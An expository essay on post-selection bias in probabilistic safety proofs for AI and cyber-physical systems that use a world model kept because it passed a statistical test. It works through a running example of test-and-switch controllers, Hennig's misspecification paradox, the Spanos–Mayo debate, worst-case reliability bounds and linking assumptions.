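# Post-selection bias in safety proofs that rely on a world model chosen because it passed a test

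## What a safety proof based on a tested world model claims

A probabilistic safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system, such as the controller of a self-driving car, fails with at most some small probability. The effects of the system's actions depend on its surroundings, so the proof needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how those surroundings behave and respond. This is usually a probability distribution over what happens next. The proof holds for the world as modelled. Engineers can check whether the model is close enough to the actual world by comparing it with data, and keep using it if they find no significant discrepancy.

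Post-selection bias arises when people use data to choose a model and then calculate error rates as if they had chosen it beforehand. For safety proofs, the worry is that a model is deployed only if it passes its test, some wrong models pass, and the proved number doesn't account for them. Whether that number is still valid, and how much it would have to be raised, depends first on what it means.

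### The proof and its parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of safety proofs based on a world model for artificial intelligence. It describes a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative guarantee using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a mathematical statement of which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. The paper criticises the usual alternative, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, because the testers may fail to find an existing flaw.

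A policy π is a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, or in the simplest case a single distribution. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. Here the number is the probability that π causes a failure when the world behaves exactly as m describes. A strong verifier proves that this probability is at most ε, the model-conditional bound.

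Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9. World models have a separate scale from 0 to 5, which runs from no model, through black-box simulators and causal models that human experts have audited, to specifications that must hold in every possible world. The separation matters because someone can compute a level-9 bound relative to a poor model.

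The main programme developing this framework is run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use such proofs to keep another AI within agreed limits. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped its funding call for specialised machine learning because it expected frontier models to acquire most of the needed skills anyway. The revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from that work into verification tools, starts with cybersecurity, and concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and certified control of physical systems is still among its intended applications. Ammann also observes that as proof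 search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which means that more of the risk lies in the world model.

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (machines in which software controls a physical process) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They call a guarantee abstract if it concerns the model and operational if it concerns the deployed system. An assumption links the two, so that if the abstract guarantee holds and the assumption is true, the operational guarantee follows. They judge that authors rarely state these assumptions in a precise, testable form. The central assumption of a probabilistic safety proof is that the world model is right, which is a stronger condition than having passed a test.

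Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They reply that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, and they offer a calculation. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should then satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. With δ at one in a million and 1,000 steps, that is about 0.999. The calculation requires a value for δ, however, and it is tempting to estimate it from the test that the model has just passed.

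### What passing a test establishes

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the world model is correct, and a rule fixed in advance that says which observations lead to rejection. The test may reject a correct model by chance. The probability of this is the false-alarm rate α, and testers choose the rule to keep α small, often at 5 or 1 per cent. The test may also pass a wrong model. Its power against a wrong model is the probability that it rejects that model, so the model passes with probability one minus the power.

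When the null hypothesis fixes a single distribution, a test has one false-alarm rate, but its power depends on the amount of data and on how the model is wrong. A test that almost always catches a gross error may almost always miss a subtle one. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter limit on false alarms also generally reduces power.

This is why a model that passes a test has not been shown to be right. Six heads in ten tosses give no reason to reject either the hypothesis that a coin is fair or the hypothesis that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and they cannot both be true. The false-alarm rate is calculated on the supposition that the model is right, so it does not give the probability that the model is right. Someone who concludes that a model is 99 per cent likely to be correct because it passed at the 1 per cent level has confused the two, a mistake statisticians call the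 inverse probability fallacy. A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, lists it among the common errors in reading tests, which persist even in people with advanced statistical training.

With learned world models, the source of the data is a further difficulty. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a delivery robot that has trained in the main corridor of a warehouse and then finds a rarely used shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the forklifts that use it never appeared in the data. The model would easily pass a test on data from the corridor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.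 A controller may therefore drift towards the model's errors, including errors, like the one about the shortcut, that the test did not cover.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check whether a verified model of a camera-guided system still applies in a new environment. They decided against a hypothesis test because it "would merely detect a significant difference" between the old environment and the new one. Instead, they report a bound β on the probability of failure inside the model and a separate figure γ for the chance that the new environment falls outside it. They guarantee with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. A safety claim that gives only ε and a note that the model passed its test leaves out the equivalent of γ.

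### The test-and-switch design

Engineers who expect that a model may be wrong can also prepare for its rejection. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts an old form of this idea from control engineering, the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety conditions are threatened. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats the asymmetry between the two controllers as fundamental: the baseline has to be safe, but it may do much less.

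Dalrymple and colleagues apply this arrangement to guaranteed safe AI. They suggest monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate and disabling the system if they appear. Switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, so they add a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has to satisfy a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the environment.

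A test-and-switch design, in its plainest form, works like this:

1. Engineers write down a world model and prove that the main controller fails with probability at most ε if the model is right.
2. Before they see the test data, they fix the test and with it the false-alarm rate α.
3. They observe the real environment and run the test.
4. If the model passes, the main controller operates and its owner quotes ε. If the model fails, the fallback operates, with a failure bound of its own that does not rely on the rejected model.

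Many real designs repeat the third step during operation. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), for instance, uses a monitor to carry guarantees from an abstract model to actual driving software. Such continual testing raises its own problems, but a single test before deployment is enough to show the effect of selection.

In Dalrymple's original thesis, the backup policy gives up task performance to stay safe in a wider variety of situations. A vehicle in fallback mode may crawl or stay in the depot. Owners will therefore want few false alarms, and with a fixed testing budget they are likely to get them by accepting a test with less statistical power.

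### A running example

Consider a controller that carries out missions one after another. It copes with everything except one kind of event, which makes the mission fail. Under the world model, this event has probability 0.00001 (one in 100,000) per mission, independently of all other missions. The proof shows that nothing else can go wrong, so the failure probability ε is also 0.00001.

To test the model, the engineers run 1,000 missions under supervision, so that an event does no harm and counts only as evidence. The model passes if no event occurs. Otherwise, the engineers reject it and the system switches to a fallback. This example assumes that the fallback is perfectly safe. No real fallback is, but the assumption ensures that every failure after the test occurs in cases where the model passed.

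If the model is right, the chance of at least one event in the test is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 0.00995, so the false-alarm rate is low, at just under 1 per cent. Now suppose the model is right that missions are independent but wrong about the probability of an event, which is actually q. The model then passes with probability (1 − q)^1000. If q is 0.01, a thousand times the modelled value, the model passes about four times in 100,000. If q is 0.001, it passes 37 per cent of the time, and if q is 0.0001, it passes 90 per cent of the time. In the last case, the event is ten times as frequent as the model predicts, but the test's power is less than 10 per cent. At the modelled rate, an event occurs once in 100,000 missions on average, and a test of 1,000 missions is too short to distinguish that rate from a somewhat higher one.

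### Four probabilities behind one sentence

Suppose the model passes the test and the manufacturer announces that the system fails with probability at most 0.00001 per mission. This claim is ambiguous. Let F be the event that the system fails on the next mission after the test, M the event that the world matches the model, and Q the event that it does not.

On the narrowest reading, the sentence states the theorem that P_M(F) ≤ ε for the main controller. The theorem does not depend on any test, and no data could overturn it. A designer needs this number to compare two controllers on the same model or to find which hazard contributes most to the total. This is also the only one of the four readings that the proof establishes directly.

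The sentence may also refer to P_M(F | pass), the probability of failure given that the test was passed, when the model is right. In the running example, one would run the test in many worlds where the event rate really is 0.00001, keep the roughly 99 per cent that pass, and count how often mission 1,001 fails in those. Designers have reason to care about this probability too, because they use the proved number only after a pass. If selection could distort that number even for a correct model, they would have to restate the theorem.

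An operator whose system has just passed cannot tell from the pass whether the world is M or Q. If it is Q, the probability of failure given a pass is P_Q(F | pass), which the proof does not bound. How far this probability can exceed ε depends on how wrong a model can be and still have a fair chance of passing. The fallback does not reduce this risk, because it is not running.

Then there is the whole-procedure failure probability, which counts both branches:

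P_Q(pass) × P_Q(F | pass) + P_Q(reject) × P_Q(F | reject)

The second term, the contribution of the fallback, is zero in the running example. A regulator who licenses many systems under one rule has good reason to look at this sum, since it gives the expected failure rate across everything the rule allows on the road, in either mode. It is also the closest of the four to established practice. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 defines reliability as the expected probability that a system fails on a random demand. They weight those demands by how often they arise in operation. Ammann's thesis likewise refers to certifying the composite behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

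The regulator's figure can also mislead. If the test rejects nine in ten systems that have the same wrong model, and the fallback never fails, then the whole-procedure probability is a tenth of the risk to passengers in a system that passes.

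## How passing the test changes the guarantee when the model is right

Passing the test may change the probability of failure even when the model is right, as the proof assumes. The proved number covers everything that can happen under the model, including a rejection, and counting only the cases with a pass can change the probabilities of other events.

### The misspecification paradox

The statistician Christian Hennig named this effect the goodness-of-fit paradox in 2007. He now calls it the misspecification paradox, after the statisticians' term for tests of a model's assumptions, misspecification tests. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2019), in *Should we test the model assumptions before running a model-based test?*, give the argument, which runs as follows:

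1. The data follow the model.
2. The test nevertheless rejects the model with some probability α greater than zero.
3. The analyst uses the model only if the test does not reject it.
4. Among the data sets that the analyst goes on to use, those that lead to rejection have probability zero, whereas under the model they have probability α.
5. The data that the analyst uses therefore do not follow the model.

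Even when an assumption is true, testing it and analysing only the data that pass makes it false for those data. This happens with any test that can give a false alarm, however well designed.

*Frequentism-as-model* (Hennig, 2020) gives the example of a sequence of 50 zeroes, then 50 ones, then 50 zeroes, and so on. Independent tosses of a fair coin are exactly as likely to produce this sequence as any irregular-looking one of the same length. A runs test, which counts unbroken stretches of the same result, will nevertheless reject the coin-tossing model because the sequence has too few stretches. An analyst who uses the model only when the data pass this test will therefore never use it with this sequence, although the model allows the sequence to occur.

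Hennig adds that selection makes independent observations dependent. If all but one of the observations leave the model close to rejection, the last one has to fit well for the model to pass. Suppose the engineers in the running example allowed at most one event in their 1,000 test missions. In any passing record with an event in the first 999 missions, the last mission would have to be uneventful, even though the missions are independent under the model. Their actual rule allows no events, so the only passing record is 1,000 uneventful missions.

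### How far a pass can raise the probability of failure

Once the rejected outcomes are gone, the probabilities of the remaining ones have to add up to one again, so each rises by the same factor, 1/P_M(pass). No event can gain more than that. For a failure F on the next mission,

P_M(F | pass) = P_M(F and pass) / P_M(pass) ≤ P_M(F) / P_M(pass) ≤ ε / (1 − α)

The equality is the definition of conditional probability. The next step holds because a failure together with a passed test cannot be more probable than a failure. The last step holds because the proof limits P_M(F) to ε and the false-alarm rate gives a right model at least a 1 − α chance of passing. The inflation factor is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) for any ε.

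| False-alarm rate α | Largest inflation factor | A proved 0.00001 becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.0000101 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.0000105 |
| 0.185 | 1.23 | 0.0000123 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.00002 |

False alarms accumulate when engineers require a model to pass several tests. Together the tests can reject a right model half the time, though few people would choose a single test that did so. Replying to the economist Aris Spanos's essay *Modeling vs. Inference in Frequentist Statistics* (2021), Hennig calculates that four independent tests at the 5 per cent level reject a right model about 18.5 per cent of the time. With fourteen such tests, the rate exceeds 50 per cent.

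Engineers may also check a model informally by looking at plots, in which case nobody knows the false-alarm rate α. Shamsudheen and Hennig suspect that it is very close to zero if people reject a model only for glaring discrepancies that are known to matter, though this depends on their competence. Even an α of 10 per cent raises the bound by only 11 per cent.

The inflation reaches its limit if every failure occurs in an outcome that passes the test, assuming that ε and α are the exact probabilities and not just upper limits. This happens in a variant of the running example where, under the model, exactly one event occurs in every batch of 100,000 missions and is equally likely to fall on any of them. The probability of an event on mission 1,001 is still 0.00001, and a test on the first 1,000 missions has a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.01. If the event falls on mission 1,001, it cannot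 have fallen in the test, so every failure on that mission follows a pass. After a pass, the event must be in the remaining 99,000 missions, so the probability that it falls on the next one rises to 1/99,000, which is 0.00001 divided by 0.99. If the test covered the first 50,000 missions instead, a pass would double the probability of an event on the next mission to 0.00002.

Dependence can also make failure less likely after a pass. If events come in clusters, so that an event happens on mission 1,001 only if one happened on mission 1,000, then a system that has passed cannot fail on its next mission. An engineer who knows ε and α but not how the test and the failure are related must allow for the worst case, ε/(1 − α).

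### When the factor is exactly one

In the original running example, the model treats missions as independent, so what happens on mission 1,001 doesn't depend on the first 1,000. P_M(F and pass) therefore equals P_M(F) × P_M(pass). The probability of passing cancels out of the fraction, and P_M(F | pass) equals P_M(F). If the model is right, the owner can quote 0.00001 after a pass without correcting it.

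The misspecification paradox still applies to the test record, because the record of a system that passed never contains an event. But the safety claim is about a later mission and does not use that record. Shamsudheen and Hennig say that in such cases the paradox holds formally but is statistically irrelevant.

This argument assumes that the test and deployment are independent under the model, but in many realistic models they aren't. Bad weather may last from the test into deployment, or the test missions may wear out the brakes. If the engineers tune the controller on the test missions, the controller depends on the test data, and a proof about the earlier version no longer covers it.

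Engineers can also avoid the inflation by proving that the probability of failure is at most ε given any possible test record, not just on average over all of them. The probability of failure after a pass is an average over the passing records, so it is also at most ε. If the model keeps track of the system's state, engineers can prove this for every record by proving the bound from every state in which the test might leave the system. This proof is harder because it has to cover worn brakes as well as new ones.

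### Bounds calculated from the test data

Independence between missions helps less when engineers use the test data for a second purpose. World models often have unknown parameters. For example, a car's braking distance might be modeled as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an unknown mean and spread. Engineers might use the same braking trials to test whether the distribution is normal and to calculate a confidence interval for the mean, then use that interval in the safety proof.

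A confidence interval has an error rate δ, the largest probability that it misses the true value when the model is right. The earlier derivation applies with "the interval misses" in place of "the system fails":

P_M(miss | pass) ≤ δ / (1 − α)

Since the model now covers many distributions, α has to be an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for every mean and spread the model allows. If δ and α are both 0.05, the error rate after a pass is at most 0.0526, so an interval described as 95 per cent reliable is at least 94.7 per cent reliable. After the four tests in Hennig's calculation, it would be at least 93.9 per cent reliable.

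These are worst cases. The trials are independent, but the test and the interval both depend on the same trials, so the cancellation from the running example doesn't necessarily occur. Whether passing the test changes the interval's error rate depends on what information each procedure uses from the data, and statisticians disagree about how often the two can use separate information.

### The case for separating test and inference

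Spanos and the philosopher Deborah Mayo are the main defenders of the view that testing a model does not compromise later inferences from it. In *Methodology in Practice* (2004), Mayo and Spanos distinguish primary questions, which analysts ask within a model, from secondary questions about whether the model's assumptions hold. Their example is a straight line fitted to the US population from 1955 to 1989, using an unrelated variable as the predictor. The fit is almost perfect. They then use the same data for a secondary question, whether the errors around the line are random, by recording only whether each error is higher or lower than the one before. A random series of 35 values would have about 23 runs of rises or falls, and this one has 18, a discrepancy with a p-value of about 0.02.

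Spanos (2010), in *Akaike-type Criteria and the Reliability of Inference*, denies that this is an illegitimate double use of data, arguing that the two procedures "pose very different questions" and, for many models, rely on distinct information. Mayo (2018), in *Tour IV More Auditing*, a chapter of her book on severe testing, likewise says that tests of assumptions are designed to be independent of the primary question.

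For the normal distribution, this can be exactly true. Given n independent observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the sample mean and sample variance are together a sufficient statistic, which means that once they are known, the rest of the data holds no further information about the unknown mean and variance. Subtracting the sample mean from each observation and dividing by the sample standard deviation gives the studentised residuals, up to a constant factor. Shifting or stretching the whole data set leaves these residuals unchanged, so their distribution does not depend on the unknown mean or variance. Statisticians call such a quantity ancillary.

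Debabrata Basu proved in 1955 that any ancillary statistic is independent of a complete sufficient statistic. A statistic is complete if the only function of it that averages to zero for every value of the unknowns is zero itself. The sample mean and variance are together sufficient and complete, so a normality test that uses only the studentised residuals is independent of a confidence interval that uses only the sample mean and variance. In the braking example, a pass would leave the interval's error rate at exactly δ.

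Spanos (2023) extends the separation to regression models and to other models built on the exponential family, a large class of distributions that includes the normal. He says it also holds approximately for methods that rely on estimates being close to normal in large samples.

The running example doesn't fit this pattern if the engineers also want to estimate the event rate from their test missions, because the test and the estimate would both use the number of events. Mayo describes a kind of test that would avoid this overlap. If trials are independent and the success probability is constant, every arrangement of a given number of successes is equally likely, so an analyst can check the arrangement without using the total. But a test that ignores the number of failures has almost no information when failures are rare. Under the engineers' model, about 99 of every 100 test records contain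 no events, so there is no arrangement to check in them.

### Hennig's reply

Hennig accepts the argument when the test and the inference are independent. In his contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), by Gelman, Haig and colleagues, he objects that the vast majority of misspecification tests are not precisely independent of the inference, so the effect needs checking case by case. His reply to Spanos's 2021 essay gives an example from regression. An observation with an extreme value of the predictor can pull the fitted line towards itself and end up with a small residual. The residuals alone can't reveal such a point, so a test for it has to use other information, and Basu's theorem may no longer apply.

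Hennig and Spanos also disagree about what to evaluate. Hennig and Shamsudheen want statisticians to "analyse the characteristics of what is actually done" by treating the model test, the main method and the alternative as a single procedure. Spanos thinks this misrepresents model testing, and in his 2021 essay he compares analysing the two stages together to building a boat in mid-ocean while racing it. He argues that it is a mistake to treat the test as a choice between two models, because a rejection does not establish any particular alternative model and a pass does not establish the original one.

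Spanos's objection has some force in science, where a researcher whose model fails can look for a better one and test that, but much less against a test-and-switch design. The fallback doesn't rely on any particular replacement for the rejected model, so nobody has to infer one. The system also has to act after either result, and the engineers have decided in advance how. Hennig asks for this kind of fixed protocol because without one nobody can calculate how the whole procedure performs.

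Following his advice reveals a drawback of testing a right model that the probability of failure after a pass leaves out. False alarms send some systems to the fallback unnecessarily. If the fallback fails with probability at most φ after a rejection, the whole-procedure failure probability under a right model is at most ε + αφ. With the perfect fallback of the running example, that probability is about 0.0000099, slightly below ε. But a fallback has to be safe under weaker assumptions, and the engineers may be able to prove only that it fails at most once in 1,000 missions. The false alarms could then add 0.00995 × 0.001, or nearly 0.00001, bringing the total to about twice ε. Here the fallback's weaker bound matters far more than the selection, which adds at most 1 per cent to the failure probability after a pass.

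The two sides disagree less about the size of the selection effect than about the principle. Hennig writes in *Frequentism-as-model* that if the model was true before the test, then in many situations "not much harm is done". In one simulation that he and Shamsudheen ran on normal data, the combined procedure had an error rate of 5.12 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent. The 1/(1 − α) bound also limits the harm, and it doesn't require independence. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the two sides disagree over whether the inflation factor is exactly 1 or could be as high as 1.01.

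Selecting a model that is right therefore causes only a small part of the problem. Hennig is more concerned about wrong models that pass, which the bound does not cover. In the running example, a model that understates the event rate tenfold will usually pass, and the system's failure probability is then ten times the proved number.

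## How much the failure probability can rise when a wrong model passes

A wrong model becomes more dangerous as its error grows, but it also becomes less likely to pass the test. The risk over the whole procedure is therefore greatest for errors of intermediate size, although the risk among systems that have passed keeps rising with the error.

### The worst case over all possible worlds

In a world Q, a test-and-switch system whose fallback fails with probability φ after a rejection has a whole-procedure failure probability of

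P_Q(pass) × P_Q(F | pass) + P_Q(reject) × φ

The engineers don't know which world is the actual one, so a claim about the whole procedure must hold in every world they still consider possible. The lowest failure probability they can honestly quote is therefore the largest value of this sum over those worlds. Dividing that value by ε gives the inflation factor.

Shamsudheen and Hennig also judge the test and both branches as a whole, but taking a maximum requires specifying which failures of the assumptions are possible. That choice can matter more than the choice of test.

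### The running example in full

Suppose the engineers consider only worlds in which missions are independent and an event has the same probability p on every mission, in the test and in service. The model passes if none of the n test missions has an event. This happens with probability (1 − p)^n. After a pass, the next mission fails with probability p. With a perfect fallback, the failure probability of the whole procedure is p(1 − p)^n.

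To find the worst event rate, differentiate with respect to p:

d/dp [p(1 − p)^n] = (1 − p)^(n−1) × [1 − (n + 1)p]

This is positive when p is below 1/(n + 1) and negative when p is above it, so the maximum is at p = 1/(n + 1). Its value is

1/(n + 1) × (n/(n + 1))^n

which is always slightly below 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 test missions, the maximum is 0.00037, some 37 times the proved 0.00001.

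| True event rate p | Chance that the model passes | Failure probability after a pass | Whole-procedure failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (model right) | 99% | 0.00001 | 0.0000099 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.001 | 0.00037 |
| 0.003 | 5% | 0.003 | 0.00015 |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.01 | 0.0000004 |

Software engineers have known this bound since the 1990s. *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) shows that a program that starts with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e·t) after time t in use. The proof assumes that programmers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, so repair plays the same role as the perfect fallback here. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) derives the version for separate test runs, which for a single fault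 is the formula above. Factory inspection has a similar peak. *Acceptance Sampling* (CQE Academy, 2019) explains that outgoing goods are worst when the incoming quality is marginal, because inspectors reject the bad lots and sort them completely.

The number of faults matters in the software version because each repair removes only one fault. In a test-and-switch design, a single event of any kind takes the main controller out of service, so only the total event rate matters. The bound therefore stays at 1/(e·n) however many kinds of event the model has missed.

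The bound is for one mission, but a vehicle in service runs many. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, calculated the worst case for a longer period. In the running example, their formula gives up to a 3.5 per cent chance that a system fails at least once in its first 100 missions after the test, compared with 0.1 per cent according to the proof. Over 1,000 missions, the chance is up to 25 per cent, compared with 1 per cent according to the proof. The event rate that gives the worst case over 1,000 missions is about 0.0007, which is lower than for shorter periods because a rarer event is more likely to escape the test and has more time to occur.

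### What a longer test costs

The engineers can reduce the worst case by testing for longer. To bring 1/(e·n) down to the proved 0.00001, they need about 36,800 missions. But even a right model allows one event per 100,000 missions, so a test of that length would reject it and put the system on the fallback with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^36,800, or about 31 per cent.

| Test missions | False-alarm rate | Worst whole-procedure failure probability | Inflation factor |
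|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.00037 | 37 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 0.000074 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.000037 | 3.7 |
| 36,800 | 31% | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.0000037 | 0.37 |

When the false-alarm rate α is small, it is close to n × ε, so the inflation factor is roughly 0.37/α. A low false-alarm rate, though reassuring for a right model, is a bad sign for a wrong one, because it comes from a short test, which lets more dangerous models pass.

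A more lenient rule improves the trade-off but takes more missions. If the engineers let the model pass with one event, the worst case is about 0.84/n. They then need 84,000 missions to bring it down to 0.00001, and the test rejects a right model 21 per cent of the time. If they allow two events, they need about 137,000 missions, and the test rejects a right model 16 per cent of the time.

All these figures assume a perfect fallback. Suppose instead that the fallback fails once in 1,000 missions. The whole-procedure failure probability is then

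φ + (p − φ)(1 − p)^n, with φ = 0.001

For 1,000 test missions, the whole procedure's failure probability is highest when p is about 0.002, where it reaches 0.0011, more than a hundred times the proved number. Longer tests barely reduce this maximum, because in a world where events are so frequent that the test is almost certain to reject the model, the system nearly always runs on the fallback and fails about as often as the fallback does. As long as such worlds are possible, the engineers can't honestly quote a failure probability below 0.001 for the whole procedure, however good their proof for the main controller is.

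### The risk in a system that has passed

When p is 0.01, the whole-procedure figure is only 0.0000004, less than a twentieth of the proved number, because almost every system with such a wrong model is on the fallback. But about four in every 100,000 such systems pass the test, and their passengers face a failure probability of 0.01 per mission, a thousand times what the owner claims.

Bishop and Bloomfield describe the same split in software. A fault with a failure rate of 4/T has about a 2 per cent chance of going undetected in a test of length T. If it does, the program keeps failing at a rate of 4/T. Otherwise, the fault is gone. The average failure rate is about 0.07/T, but no actual program fails at that rate.

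No inflation factor can make the guarantee hold under the pass-conditional reading unless the engineers limit the possible worlds. For any bound below 1 that the owner quotes, there is a world with a higher event rate in which the model still has some chance of passing. That chance may be tiny, but conditioning on a pass divides by it, so it cancels out. The only bound that holds in every such world is 1, which guarantees nothing. A longer test makes a pass less likely in these worlds, but it doesn't make a system that has passed in one of them any safer.

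The engineers can limit the worlds by excluding those in which the model was very unlikely to pass, for example those where it had less than a 5 per cent chance. The event rate can then be at most about 0.003, which is 300 times the proved number, and the owner has to state the 5 per cent threshold with this bound. The engineers can instead give each world a prior probability, but that raises other questions.

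Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, discuss a similar choice in economics, where researchers often test an assumption before estimating a policy's effect. They suggest that a critic of a published study will ask whether its result is right given that the assumption passed, while a funder may care more about the chance that a planned study will both pass and get the right answer. A passenger's position is close to the critic's. A regulator, like the funder, has to judge the procedure before knowing the test's result.

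### When service differs from the test

So far we have assumed that an event is as likely in service as in the test. Without that assumption, the engineers have to allow for a world in which test missions follow the model exactly and every later mission fails. In that world, the model passes with probability 1 − α, just as it would if it were right, and failure after a pass is certain. The whole-procedure failure probability is then at least 1 − α, which in the running example is 0.99, or 99,000 times the proved number.

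A better test can't lower this figure. The test data in this world have exactly the distribution that the model predicts, so any test with false-alarm rate α passes the model with probability 1 − α. The engineers could reduce the risk only by accepting more false alarms, and sending systems to the fallback at random at the same rate would reduce it just as much.

A world that extreme is unlikely, but milder versions are common. In Delgrange's warehouse, the robot's training data came from a corridor without the forklifts that use the shortcut. Bishop shows that the recorded reliability of a commercial teleswitch dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, and suggests that the device may have moved from field trials to full operation at that point. Even a small difference between test and operation can push the failure probability far above a small ε. If one service mission in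 10,000 takes a route that the test never covered, and the system always fails there, those missions alone raise the failure probability after a pass to ten times the proved number.

### Linking assumptions

To rule out such worlds, engineers need a linking assumption, namely that a model error too small for the test to detect can do only limited harm in deployment. The strictest version in the running example is that p is the same in the test and in service. A looser version is that events are up to γ times as frequent in service as in the test. With a perfect fallback, the worst case is then γ/(e·n), so a γ of 10 raises it from 0.00037 to 0.0037.

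Mikhaeil and Harshaw formally state an assumption of this kind. They study difference-in-differences, a method that estimates a policy's effect by comparing how outcomes changed in places that adopted it and in places that didn't. The method assumes that without the policy the two groups would have followed parallel trends. Researchers can compare the trends before the policy starts, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it. Jonathan Roth and others had found that the usual confidence intervals can miss the true effect far too often after such a check.

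Let S_pre measure how far the trends depart from parallel before the policy, and S_post how far they would have departed afterwards without it. The conditional extrapolation assumption is that if S_pre is at most a chosen threshold M, then S_post is no larger than S_pre. If S_pre is above M, the assumption doesn't limit S_post, and the error in the estimated effect can be arbitrarily large. When the preliminary test puts S_pre below M, the researchers report an interval widened in proportion to the estimated S_pre, with a multiplier that grows with the length of the period after the policy. The intervals are valid in large samples if S_pre isn't too close to M, because the test can easily put a value near M on the wrong side.

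Mikhaeil and Harshaw acknowledge that data cannot confirm this assumption, just as they cannot confirm parallel trends. They therefore use a sensitivity analysis, in which they let S_post be up to γ times S_pre and report the largest γ for which the study still finds an effect. The owner of a safety-critical system could do the same. If a regulator accepts a whole-procedure failure probability of 0.001, 1,000 test missions and a perfect fallback are enough as long as events are no more than about 2.7 times as frequent in service as in the test. People who know the roads and the vehicle can debate whether this limit on the increase is plausible.

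Multiplying by γ doesn't account for events that never happen under test conditions, however. γ times a rate of zero is still zero, so the assumption implies that these events never happen in service either. The forklifts in the shortcut violate this assumption for every value of γ. To cover such hazards, the engineers would have to add a separate allowance η for events that occur only in service. A world with no events in testing and a rate of η in service always passes the test, so the justified figure can't fall below η however many missions the engineers run. They can claim 0.00001 only if they have some other reason to believe that η is no larger than that.

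How large γ might be in practice depends on how closely the test resembles the system's use. Bishop studied this with a program that calculates a nuclear reactor's power and decides whether to shut it down. He assumed that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often the program executes the faulty code. He ran the program 10,000 times with each of three distributions of inputs, then calculated the factor by which the reliability bound would have to be multiplied if testing used one distribution and operation used another. The factor ranged from 0.9 to 346.

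The largest multiplier came from testing mostly with central input values and then operating mostly near the extremes. Much of the program's logic checks for extreme values, and the central inputs rarely reached it. Six of the 140 executable pieces of code never ran. The calculated limit for a change from this test to any possible pattern of use was 1,059. When the test gave all input values equal weight, the largest multiplier Bishop observed was 1.21. Engineers can therefore make a linking assumption more believable by testing rare conditions more often than they expect to meet them. If supervised missions were as unrepresentative as the central inputs, the worst-case failure probability of 0.00037 would rise to about 0.13.

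When Bishop measured the program's 12 known faults under the different distributions, the failure rates stayed within the rescaled bounds. This is evidence for the link, though the program was small and its inputs were simple. He also concedes that the assumption can fail, because the program may execute a piece of code as often as before but with more of the values that trigger the fault. A learned controller may have no separate pieces of code for different situations, so it would be harder to say what should be counted.

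Some methods tolerate the errors that a test misses. Shamsudheen and Hennig simulated a procedure that compares two groups' averages with a t-test if the data pass a test of normality, and with a rank-based test if they don't. With moderately skewed data, the normality test rejected the wrong model only 39 per cent of the time. Yet the whole procedure reported a nonexistent difference in 5.3 per cent of cases, against an intended 5 per cent, an inflation factor of about 1.06. The increase was small because moderate skewness has little effect on a comparison of averages. The running example lacks this tolerance because its model gets the failure rate itself wrong.

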